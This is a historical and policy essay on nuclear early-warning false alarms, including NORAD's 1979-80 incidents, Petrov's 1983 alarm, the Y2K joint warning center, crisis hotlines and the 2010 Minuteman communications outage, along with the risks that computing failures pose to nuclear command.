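When warning data looked threatening or ambiguous, officers at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command center and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland discussed it by telephone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, describes three levels of call. A missile display conference involved the duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order the first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever convened one.

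The first level, the display conference, was routine. In 1979 officers held 1,544 display conferences about harmless events and 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69, respectively. Only four alarms in those eighteen months reached the second level. In October 1979 a coastal radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles in training, and one of the missiles appeared to have an unusual range of possible targets. Computer errors caused the other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980.

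A real attack should also appear first on the satellites, then on the coastal radars that watch for submarine missiles, and then on the Arctic radars. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), by the military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference one afternoon in June 1978. A computer mistake at a radar caused it. That radar would be among the last to detect an attack, so the officers thought a real one very unlikely from the start.

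### Test data on the live screens

Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to Carter that the display in November 1979 included more than 200 missiles from submarines, in an account that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. The National Security Archive gives a total of 1,400 missiles, which fits Brown's figure if most were land-based. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the data were false and began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference.

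At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president. Forden writes that crews in the underground launch centers for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on "full alert", but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear force to raise its readiness. Brown had a reason to sound reassuring, but he also had the operational reports. His account is compatible with a preliminary warning to missile crews but not with a full alert.

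Data from the sensors showed that the alarm was false. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had found none of the submarine missiles on the display. SAC and the Pentagon could check this without NORAD, because the satellites and the main coastal radar sent their data directly to all four posts. Within a minute, officers at both places had noticed the mismatch. By Brown's account, the conference judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes before NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way. Eight minutes is more than half the flight time of a missile from a submarine near the coast.

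The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) traces the 1979 false alarm to a software test on NORAD's operational computers, during which a simulated attack passed "inexplicably" into the regular display. It says newspapers distorted this when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request was refused for lack of money.

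### The complaint from Moscow

American newspapers carried the story on 11 November, and three days later the Soviet ambassador delivered a message to Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Brezhnev expressed "extreme anxiety" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow such incidents (Brezhnev 1979, *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*). He was also troubled by reports that Carter and his defense secretary had not been told at the time.

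Carter's advisers disagreed about whether Brezhnev meant what he wrote. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as the opening of a propaganda campaign and wanted a sharp answer. Marshall Shulman (1979), the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, asked whether Washington wouldn't worry if a similar Soviet alert sent a dozen planes into the air. He wrote that such false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Odom's side prevailed, and the American reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Moscow answered that its concern had been natural.

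Shulman's question was the right one, whatever Brezhnev's motives were, because Soviet officers could have seen the planes take off without knowing why. The National Security Archive leaves open whether Soviet intelligence detected the alert as it happened or only read about it. If Soviet leaders learned of the alert only from newspapers, they learned its harmless cause at the same time. During a worldwide communications failure, a foreign government might see the planes and get no explanation for days.

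Explanations of false alarms can also be wrong. In a cable briefing NATO allies two weeks later, the State Department attributed the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan later found that this alert had never occurred.

### Random twos

Two more mistakes with test data followed in March 1980, despite the precautions introduced after November. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that on 5 March a radar computer being tested classified a simulated target as real. The next day, a worker at a satellite ground station in Australia followed a mistaken instruction and set a switch to the wrong position, which sent out test data as genuine. Everyone involved had known about the second test for three days and was already on an open voice line, so they recognized the error at once and no forces moved.

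The alarms of May and June came instead from a faulty 46-cent chip in a small computer that prepared NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the lines worked. They had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. The chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos at random, so different posts received different numbers. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route and never showed a false missile, and its staff had no display of what they were sending to the other posts.

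The table follows Brown's report to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Fort Ritchie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles for six seconds | No false display reported | Thousands of missiles, briefly |
| 3 June | 2, then 200; after six minutes, 2,020 | Nothing for twelve minutes, then 200, then 220 that had supposedly landed | No false display reported |
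| 6 June | 2,000 | A few | 2,020 |

On 3 June the first two missiles appeared on SAC's display at 2:26 a.m. Officers there telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. In under two minutes SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered the alert crews to board their bombers and tankers and start the engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of attack, however doubtful. The president's command plane taxied into position for takeoff and stopped there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

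All four posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, but the alert lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon duty officer then convened a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat and to end the incident. But under the standing procedures, any such meeting of senior officers also signaled the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post. The plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and it stayed up for several hours.

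Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false data went out again. Engineers had added a program to catch the error, but the program missed it at first. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. The alarm did not go beyond a missile display conference, and the command planes did not move. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The suspected chip did not fail in later tests, which evidently surprised Carter.

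One of these alarms produced the best-known story of the period. Robert Gates, a former White House aide, recalled Brzezinski's account of a 3 a.m. call in which Odom told him that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate, and he was a minute from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The 3 a.m. call fits June much better because the November alarm began in the morning, but the training tapes Gates mentions were part of the November alarm. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski may have been hearing alarming totals after the duty officers had stopped believing them.

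### How the officers knew

Air Force personnel gave Hart and Goldwater's investigators three reasons for rejecting the June 1980 data: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change in any pattern that a real attack would produce, and the numbers differed between command posts.

The third reason is strong because the posts were supposed to receive the same information. In a real attack, any error in the totals would normally be the same at every post. A fault that corrupted each message separately would make the totals differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that the posts would disagree this badly in 1 of 100 real attacks but in 9 of 10 faults of this kind. The disagreement then multiplies the odds of a fault rather than an attack by 90.

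Agreement between command posts is weak evidence of an attack if one computer feeds them all. In November 1979, several posts showed the same false attack because they all got it from NORAD. Only a comparison with the sensors could expose the error, and that comparison was useful only because the officers knew the sensors were working, since a dead satellite link would also have shown no missiles.

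Hart and Goldwater found "an air of confusion" after the officers had recognized the data as false, and asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with erroneous data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would teach people to ignore a real one.

### What changed

NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, but lost some displays that its staff used for detailed assessment. It added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the original data, a display of what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm that sounded whenever an active warning went out. The line-checking messages no longer looked like attack warnings. A separate test center began limited work in September 1980, after the Pentagon quickly found the money. GAO, the congressional audit office, later put the cost of the repairs and related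 changes at over $16 million.

The command posts also kept a secure voice line open between them, so an officer could overrule a false display by talking to the others. The line was one of the cheapest changes and probably one of the most useful.

The rules for moving forces changed too. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, explained to Carter that SAC had reacted so readily because, with airborne alert over, it had to prepare its bombers on the ground at any sign of attack. But a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive's collection records that in June 1980 the Joint Chiefs told commanders not to move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed them. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare the warning with the sensor data before sending crews to their planes. This delayed the response a little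 to avoid false alerts. The detailed procedures remain secret. The Department of Defense's memorandum on them, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), was released in January 2025 with that passage blacked out.

### Five missiles over Moscow's screens

The American alarms ended when officers checked the sensors directly, but the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors themselves. Soviet leaders were then unusually afraid of a surprise attack. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for nuclear war the agency's main objective.

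The Soviet warning satellites had been in service for about a year. Their sensors pointed toward the edge of the Earth rather than straight down, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflections from clouds would seldom cause false alarms. Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected an unusual amount of sunlight toward the satellite. The system reported several missile launches.

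Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at the bunker that monitored the satellites. He had been trained to expect a massive American strike, and he saw little sense in starting a war with five missiles. He told journalists that he therefore did not report the alarm as a real attack. His reasoning was sound, but it worked only because the error was small. Forden points out that if the reflections had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. The test data at NORAD in 1979 showed a massive attack, so the same reasoning would not have exposed that error.

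Petrov kept a false warning from reaching frightened leaders who would have had only minutes to judge it, but he was not the only safeguard against a launch. He had no missiles under his command. His superiors would have had to accept his report, and the political leadership would have had to order a launch. Soviet ground radars would have detected no warheads, although that evidence would have arrived late in the supposed attack. Forden suggests that the high command might not have gone to war on a warning from a new system alone. Little is documented about what proof it would have demanded, so nobody can say how likely a launch was. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates Petrov's role by repeating the popular version, in which only his doubts stopped the Soviet Union from launching.

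The Soviet Union apparently responded by placing warning satellites in a second type of orbit, where they viewed the missile fields from another angle. Sunlight could then cause a false detection on one satellite without affecting all of them.

### Safety or luck

Officials who studied the American alarms generally found them reassuring. Brown concluded in 1979 that the system had corrected its errors before they could spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that June 1980 had not brought the country at all close to nuclear war, because people had recognized the machines' errors. In the State Department memorandum *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm and said it had no direct part in any decision to retaliate. These arguments are quite strong, since starting a bomber's engines is a long way from launching it, and several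 more people would have had to make mistakes before anyone fired a weapon.

Others thought the margin of safety was thinner. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions." Sagan argued that officers might have responded more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. He also thought that by blaming a cheap chip or a misplaced tape, officials avoided asking why the system allowed such small errors to spread so far. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, argued that including launch under attack in the war plans weakened the older safeguard of waiting for firm confirmation.

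The record of safely handled alarms cannot settle this dispute. If each threat assessment conference had a 50 percent chance of reaching a disastrous conclusion, four in a row would still end safely 1 time in 16. The 147 display conferences about possible threats are better evidence, but they show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the risk at each was below about 2 percent. The decades since without a mistaken launch are much stronger evidence, but mainly about alarms that occurred while most of the warning system was working.

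The officers in 1979 and 1980 had working satellites, radars and telephones, and they used all three. A general computing failure might leave them with none. Even the direct sensor data passed through ground stations, and the Australian mistake of March 1980 began at one of them. That mistake was harmless largely because people were already talking to one another. Corrupted data would be much harder to dismiss at posts that could not telephone each other, because no officer could discover that another post's screens showed a different attack.

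The 1980 rule on moving forces does not resolve the problem either. It requires commanders to hold their forces still until the sensors confirm a warning, which is sensible while the sensors work. If the sensors have stopped working, they cannot confirm a warning, and a commander who fears for his bombers has a strong reason to disregard the rule. After the June alarms, Odom recommended in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* that the need for quick decisions be reduced. He wanted command posts and communications that could survive even a very large attack, so that a president could respond when he chose rather than in the "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD."

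## The year 2000 date change and the joint American and Russian warning centre

The American and Russian governments knew to the minute when the year 2000 date change might make their computers fail, and they had months to prepare for the chance that one of them would mistake the failure for an attack. The officers on duty during most of the earlier alarms had no such notice.

Many programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so a computer could read "00" as 1900. A program calculating the time since its last sensor reading might get minus 99 years and then reject good data or stop. In *Russia, U.S. to Set Up Joint Early Warning Center*, an article for the Defense Department's news service, Garamone (1999) explained that nobody knew what all the world's computers would do.

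American officials thought there was virtually no chance that the year 2000 fault would launch a missile. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center* reports that they were more worried that Russia's warning satellites might produce false data or shut down. Russia had little to check the satellite data against. Steinbruner writes in *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* that Russia's system could not watch every attack route continuously with even one kind of sensor, let alone the two that dual phenomenology requires.

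Specialists disagreed about which kind of failure to fear. Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, told The Washington Times (1999) that a false signal could start Russia's launch-on-warning procedures. Peter Pry, a congressional staff member who had worked for the CIA, thought people had exaggerated the danger of a false attack signal, but he worried that if a radar went dark, the Russian general staff might ask, "Is this the first wave of attack?" Peter Verga, a Pentagon official, expected that a dead Russian radar would just mean a local power cut. Verga's explanation was more likely, but the general staff would have had to reach the same conclusion at a time when NATO's expansion and its air war against Serbia had made Russia suspicious of the West.

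### Russian officers in Colorado

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in September 1998 to share information on missile launches. The two countries could not build a permanent center in Russia before the end of 1999, so the United States proposed a temporary one in Colorado Springs. Russia broke off the talks in the spring of 1999 to protest the bombing of Serbia and returned late that summer. The two defense ministers signed the agreement on 13 September (Kozaryn, 1999, *US and Russia Will Share Early Warning Missile Launch Data*). The break was a bad sign for the idea of a joint center, because Russia had left the talks during the sort of crisis in which it might have needed one.

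The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability occupied part of an office building at Peterson Air Force Base, 12 miles from NORAD's warning center in Cheyenne Mountain. Each crew had three American officers, three Russian officers and two American military translators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000). The joint watch ran around the clock from 30 December to 15 January. Steinbruner gives wider dates, 21 December to 16 January, which may include training and departure. He counts eighteen Russian officers in all, while the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* gives the number as nineteen.

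The crews watched for missiles with a range of 500 kilometers or more. For each launch, NORAD would give them the time of liftoff, the launch point, the direction, the time and place of impact, the type of booster, and whether there was one missile or several. They saw these results only after NORAD had processed the sensor data. Russia contributed no electronic data because it did not want to reveal its system's strengths and weaknesses to the Americans. Its officers could, however, pass on information by telephone.

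A secure line connected the joint centre in Colorado with Moscow's warning centre. If screens in Russia went dark or showed an American launch, Russian officers could call their colleagues in Colorado, who would check whether the American display showed a launch and tell them.

Blair called the center "just a Band-Aid" and doubted that it would settle much. If Moscow's own system reported an attack, it was unclear whether Russian commanders would believe that system or the information coming from an American air base. A country planning a surprise attack would also have a strong reason to hide it from the foreign officers at its base. The center relied on NORAD alone for its data, so a fault in NORAD's computers could have given the Russian officers false information or none.

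I think Blair's objection is strongest for a false attack and weaker for a blackout.

Russian officers at the centre could have seen for themselves whether the Americans' computers had failed too. A government whose own screens had failed would badly need to know this, because an attacker would be unlikely to disable its own warning systems.

### The night of 31 December

The times below come from The Washington Times, the Pentagon's press briefings, Nextgov's *Koskinen says U.S. all clear for now; Russian scud a Y2K dud* (1999), and Myers's *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (2000).

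| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| Afternoon | American officials report that satellites have detected a Russian missile firing |
| 4 p.m. | Midnight in Moscow |
| 7 p.m. | Midnight Greenwich time, which American forces use; a ground station for spy satellites fails |
| 9 to 10 p.m. | A backup procedure gets the station working again at reduced capacity |
| About 9:30 p.m. | The admiral monitoring the date change tells reporters there have been no problems |

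Russian troops had fired three short-range Scud missiles into Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatists. The Scuds' range was below the 500-kilometer limit, and an American official said that seeing such launches had become routine. Yeltsin also resigned that day, which surprised the officers in Colorado. Verga said at the 1 January *DoD News Briefing* (Department of Defense, 2000) that the center had handled no incident that met its criteria, and that the repaired hotlines and their backups had worked.

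The ground station belonged to the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. The satellite kept transmitting, but for two to three hours nobody could process what it sent. The satellites that watch for missile launches were unaffected.

The repair for the date fault had caused the failure. At the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January, the Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said that engineers had tested the repair in sections but never from end to end, because a full test would have meant switching the system off. Two of the sections were incompatible. Staff processed data by hand, at about half the normal capacity at first and about 90 percent two days later.

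The admiral who told reporters that all was well had not heard about the failure. Bacon said that a fault like this would normally go unreported until the next day. According to CBS News, John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, said the Pentagon would not have announced it before a backup was running anyway, to avoid revealing a weakness to adversaries. That rule is sensible for one broken ground station, but in a worldwide failure every government that followed it would hide its own outages, and its rivals would lose some of the best evidence that nobody had attacked them.

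### What the calendar supplied

Everyone knew the date and understood the cause, so officers would have had a ready explanation for a failure at midnight. In the earlier example of SAC's dead telephones, lines that met at one shared point had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing by accident, and the odds after they failed were 200 to 1 against an attack. If officers had instead expected a known fault with a 1 in 10 chance of cutting the lines that night, the odds would have been 20,000 to 1 against an attack. However, an attacker could have chosen the same night in the hope that officers would blame the calendar, and working satellites were the protection against that.

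The fault also moved with midnight from one time zone to the next. By 5 p.m. in Washington, 40 countries had entered the new year without reports of major trouble. Three hours before their own clocks changed, American commanders could see how Moscow had fared.

Preparation accounts for much of the rest. The Pentagon spent $3.6 billion on its own systems and, according to The Washington Times, $10 million on Russian weapons computers. Technicians checked the Moscow hotline and added backup telephone connections. Even so, Hamre could not say whether a brief power loss at the American base on Diego Garcia was related to the date change. In an unannounced failure, officials would face that uncertainty everywhere at once, without repaired hotlines or Russian officers already in Colorado.

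### The permanent center

On 4 June 2000 Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) lists minimizing the consequences of a false missile warning as one of the center's aims. The $7 million center was to occupy a former school north of the city and open by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). This time both countries would report launches, including those of space rockets and of some missiles belonging to other states.

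Steinbruner thought the terms were good enough for ordinary conditions, when officers could easily establish that no attack was under way, but he was less confident about a confrontation. The two sides would exchange processed results without any estimate of uncertainty, which would make them hard to compare with a country's own data. The reports would show whether there was one missile or several, but not the exact number, which commanders would most want to know. Each of these restrictions protected a secret but also left a suspicious government with unanswered questions.

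The center never opened. George W. Bush's administration, which took office in January 2001, wanted missile defenses that Russia opposed, and it put the agreement under review. Russia wanted the United States to pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and to accept liability for the construction, Fox News reported. By the summer of 2001, the building stood empty on an overgrown lot. *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), a leaked State Department cable, records that lawyers were still discussing liability seven years later. The same disputes had also held up an agreement on announcing launches in advance.

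Taxes and liability are solvable problems. With the year 2000 deadline approaching, the two countries had opened the Colorado center within four months of signing. Without a deadline, neither government seems to have wanted the Moscow center enough to make concessions.

### Channels at the end of 2026

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline for written messages since 1963. They also have nuclear risk reduction centers, which exchange notices about missiles and other forces. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace American interest in such measures to proposals that Ronald Reagan made in 1982 and to the crises of 1983. The two governments agreed in 1987 to create the centers, and a year later to announce test launches of long-range missiles in advance.

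New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections and regular data exchanges. The two countries also told each other when they moved nuclear weapons. Michigan Public (2026) quotes an estimate of more than 25,000 such notices over the treaty's life, or more than four a day. These notices showed officers what was normal, so a missile leaving its base for maintenance did not look like preparation for war.

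Russia suspended its part in inspections in 2023, before New START expired, as *After New START* (2026) notes. A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*. That promise does not restore the inspections or the notices. The expiry did not end the hotline, the risk reduction centers or the 1988 launch agreement, which have a separate legal basis, but it removed much of the centers' regular work. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes nuclear-armed states as investing in deterrence rather than cooperation.

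Washington and Beijing have fewer crisis channels than Washington and Moscow, but they are adding more. At their September 2026 summit they agreed to set up a line for incidents involving AI and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Shortly before the summit, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, as AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She regards them as confidence-building measures, which can make a rival's behavior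 easier to understand without limiting its forces.

A general computing failure would threaten all of these channels. Generators and satellite terminals might keep a hotline powered and connected, but it also needs working equipment at both ends. If each end independently had a 70 percent chance of surviving, the link would have a 49 percent chance. A line that shared no software or network with the failed systems would be more likely to survive. The routine notices depend on up-to-date information from many bases, so they would probably be disrupted sooner than a simple message between leaders.

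### CATALINK

CATALINK is a proposed crisis link for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, designed to work without power grids, the internet or undersea cables. The idea came out of meetings at Stanford University in 2019, and the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* describes its guiding principle as "radical simplicity", meaning as few components as possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) sets out three parts. A leader types a text message on a small device called the Puck, and a second device, the Broker, routes it. The third part is a permanently active mesh of radio relays that use several frequencies. If ordinary networks are down, the message can travel over this mesh and go around a failed relay.

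Each state would build its own equipment from a public design, using suppliers it trusts. This reduces the risk that one bad component would disable every device, but a mistake in the shared code could still do so. To reduce that risk, the designers would keep the code short enough for users to understand every line, and would prove mathematically that it does what it should.

Messages would take minutes to arrive, which would be quick enough for a blackout lasting hours but very slow if a warning screen also showed missiles 15 minutes away. The device also could not make a message believable. If an innocent government would send a reassurance nine times in ten and an attacker eight times in ten (invented figures again), receiving one would hardly change the odds that the sender was attacking. A leader would learn more from an offer that could be checked, such as keeping bombers on the ground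 where satellites or observers could still see them.

The Swiss and German foreign ministries support CATALINK, and its team held a workshop in Geneva in February 2026. It is still a design, and it needs preparation in calmer times and the backing of most nuclear-armed states, ideally all. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, leaders can exchange messages only after their governments have exchanged encryption keys in person, so two governments that had not done this before a blackout could not use the link during one.

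## The United States: fifty missiles out of contact in 2010 and the option to launch under attack

Leaders need to be able to communicate with their own nuclear forces as well as with their rivals. Early on 23 October 2010, the Air Force lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, a third of the base's Minuteman III force. No warning screen showed an attack, and there was no international crisis. VICE News later reconstructed the night from emails, internal reports and transcripts of phone calls that a Philadelphia lawyer had published. These records show what the people on duty thought before they had an explanation.

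### A squadron goes black

The 50 missiles belong to one squadron, which has five underground launch control centers. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, each center normally controls ten missiles but electronically queries all 50 to check their condition. The centers take turns on a shared communications system. In *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, Cronk (2010) quotes the Air Force spokesman John Thomas as saying that one center "didn't wait to take its turn" that night. The messages interfered with one another, and the crews got information they couldn't verify, though the missiles may have been answering the whole time.

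This was another common-mode failure. The squadron had five centers so that it could lose some and still control its missiles, but all five used the same system, so a fault at one center cut off the other four.

Shortly before 2 a.m. a lieutenant phoned support staff and told them he had "no idea what's happening right now", then had to hang up because another officer was shouting orders. At 3:17 a.m. commanders woke a colonel. The caller first assured him that nothing had launched and nobody was dead, then reported a "black squadron", meaning that the base had lost contact with missiles. Contact had probably returned by then, since most accounts put the outage at about 45 minutes. Roosevelt, in *Command Closes In on Root Cause of October Nuke Incident*, gives 46.

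During the outage the crews could not read the status of any missile. According to press reports collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), the alarms that detect intruders at the silos and the removal of a warhead were also offline. VICE News adds that the crews could not have stopped an unauthorized launch. But the telephones worked, an aircraft could still have launched the missiles on the president's order, and staff could tell that the missiles had not left their silos.

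The Air Force said the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected", but according to the press reports, only an aircraft could have controlled them. These statements can both be true if the Air Force was counting the aircraft. In that case, for three quarters of an hour a backup was the only means of launching 50 missiles, and the Air Force's statement did not mention this.

The crews isolated the fault and moved control of all 50 missiles to one center. Three more centers soon rejoined the network, and the fifth stayed offline so engineers could study it. Meanwhile, security forces with television cameras went to each of the 50 silos, which took several hours. The physical check was much slower than the electronic repair, but it was better evidence against tampering because it did not depend on the equipment that had just failed.

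Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, learned of the outage immediately and told Defense Secretary Robert Gates. Officials also briefed President Obama.

### A loose card

The first press reports attributed the outage to a power failure, but the Air Force denied this. A Pentagon spokesman told the Associated Press (2010) that a computer component had probably failed. Records reviewed by VICE News show that a maintenance worker had installed a new circuit card about ten hours before the outage, and that the card was loose, leaving a gap of a sixteenth of an inch. Either vibration had shifted it or the worker had not seated it properly.

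The Air Force had lost contact with a whole squadron the same way twice before, on 5 June and 28 August 1998. Workers were installing new circuit cards during the June failure. An officer who knew about this history and the previous afternoon's repair would have had a good explanation within minutes. The lieutenant on the phone evidently didn't have it. A repair had also caused the spy satellite station's failure at the start of 2000, so a maintenance log is a sensible place to look first when a system goes silent. But one base's log would not show why other bases had gone silent at the same moment.

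The Pentagon spokesman said the outage was not significant, but John Noonan, a former launch officer at Warren, called it "a big deal" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ex-Missileer* because one bad circuit board had made the Air Force lose control of 50 missiles. His complaint was about reliability, which the lack of harm doesn't address.

### Bruce Blair's concerns

After the Warren outage, Obama ordered an inquiry into whether an outsider could break into the arsenal's computers and launch a weapon. The investigators finished an 88-page report, known as Red Domino, in December 2011, and it was still classified when VICE News wrote about it in 2017. Blair, who had been a launch officer responsible for 50 Minuteman missiles in Montana from 1972 to 1974, claimed that the investigators had found the Minuteman force vulnerable to "a disabling cyberattack". But Robert Morris, a retired colonel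 who had helped write the report, said that "everything came back clean".

The two men may have been addressing different questions. Obama had asked about an unauthorized launch, whereas Blair was describing an attack that would stop the missiles from working. An investigator could find that such an attack was possible and still report that nobody could launch a missile without authorization. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened without seeing the document.

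Blair was more worried about the warning data a president would see. He said it might be "a mirage that somebody has created" and that the president would get only a very short briefing on it. Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, then responsible for nuclear matters on the Air Force staff, replied that there were many levels of safeguards and "a very rigid command-and-control system". He also denied that the missiles were on hair-trigger alert.

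Weinstein's reply deals with only part of the problem. The safeguards confirm that an order comes from the president, but they would not stop an order from a president who believed a false warning, because the order would be genuine and the crews' codes would match.

Andrew Futter, who studies cyber threats to nuclear weapons, did not think age alone made the old, isolated equipment bad. But he worried that once it was replaced, future officers might not understand their systems well enough to recognize false reports as their predecessors had. Fixing the failure at Warren meant finding a loose card. A fault in a large body of modern software could take far longer to find, and that delay matters a great deal when a failure is unexplained.

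### When the links fail

American planners prepare for lost communications mainly by keeping other ways to send orders. Strategic Command's operations center normally sends launch messages to the silos, bombers and submarines. If the center fails, the E-6B aircraft takes over. Cortino and Murphy expect a new Navy aircraft, the E-130J, to take over the E-6B's radio relay to submarines in the late 2020s, while the Air Force replaces the airborne launch equipment. In 1961 the Air Force developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes from the sky if leaders had no other way to transmit them.

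None of this equipment helps if nobody can reach the president. When a president dies, the vice president succeeds, followed by the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the Cabinet in a fixed order. But losing contact with the president does not by itself transfer presidential power. Under the Constitution, the vice president and a majority of the Cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but they would have to communicate with one another first. In a blackout, officials might not know whether the president was alive, and two of them might each believe they were next in line.

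Predelegation is another way to allow a launch when the president is unavailable. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes how Cold War presidents gave some commanders authority to launch under certain conditions. This makes a decapitation strike less useful to an attacker, but a commander cut off by an accident might believe that those conditions existed, a weakness the Pentagon's 1960 study had warned about.

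An American crew may launch only on a valid order given by a person, so losing contact does not by itself authorize a launch. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that artificial intelligence should not compromise the practice of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations* reports that the administration also promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. Both statements are about AI, but the principle of requiring human action also rules out a system that would fire automatically if it lost contact with headquarters.

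Crews also have to guard against false orders. Blair (2003) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found a weakness in naval communications through which an outsider might have sent submarines a launch order. The Navy then gave Trident submarine crews elaborate new instructions for confirming that an order was real. These checks make an unauthorized launch less likely but an authorized one slower. A damaged network might make confirmation harder just when a genuine order came through, though submarines can tolerate the delay.

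The rule about silence applies to the people who carry out orders. It does not cover how a president should interpret a blackout, and it would not prevent him from ordering a launch if he believed an attack had caused the blackout.

### The case for launching under attack

*Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) points out that American policy is not to *rely* on launching before enemy warheads arrive. The military still keeps the option, mainly because the silos are easy targets. An attacker who expects the missiles to be gone before his warheads land gains little by striking first.

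Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, took roughly this view in the debate of the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive. He saw the option as a way to strengthen deterrence. Fred Iklé, who later served in the Reagan administration, attacked the idea in the Washington Post. The argument faded as relations with the Soviet Union improved in the later 1980s, and the Minuteman force was still on alert when the Cold War ended.

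Defenders also argue that taking missiles off alert would create a new danger, because a government that did so in calm times would want to put them back on alert in a crisis, and its rival would see the preparations. The Obama administration considered lower alert rates in its 2010 posture review and rejected them, partly because they would give a rival "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI).

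This objection has some force in a computing failure. Crews with broken computers might be unable to put their missiles back on alert, and a government that knew this could feel more exposed than one whose missiles were ready. But missiles that take days to prepare cannot be fired by mistake in the first ten minutes of a blackout.

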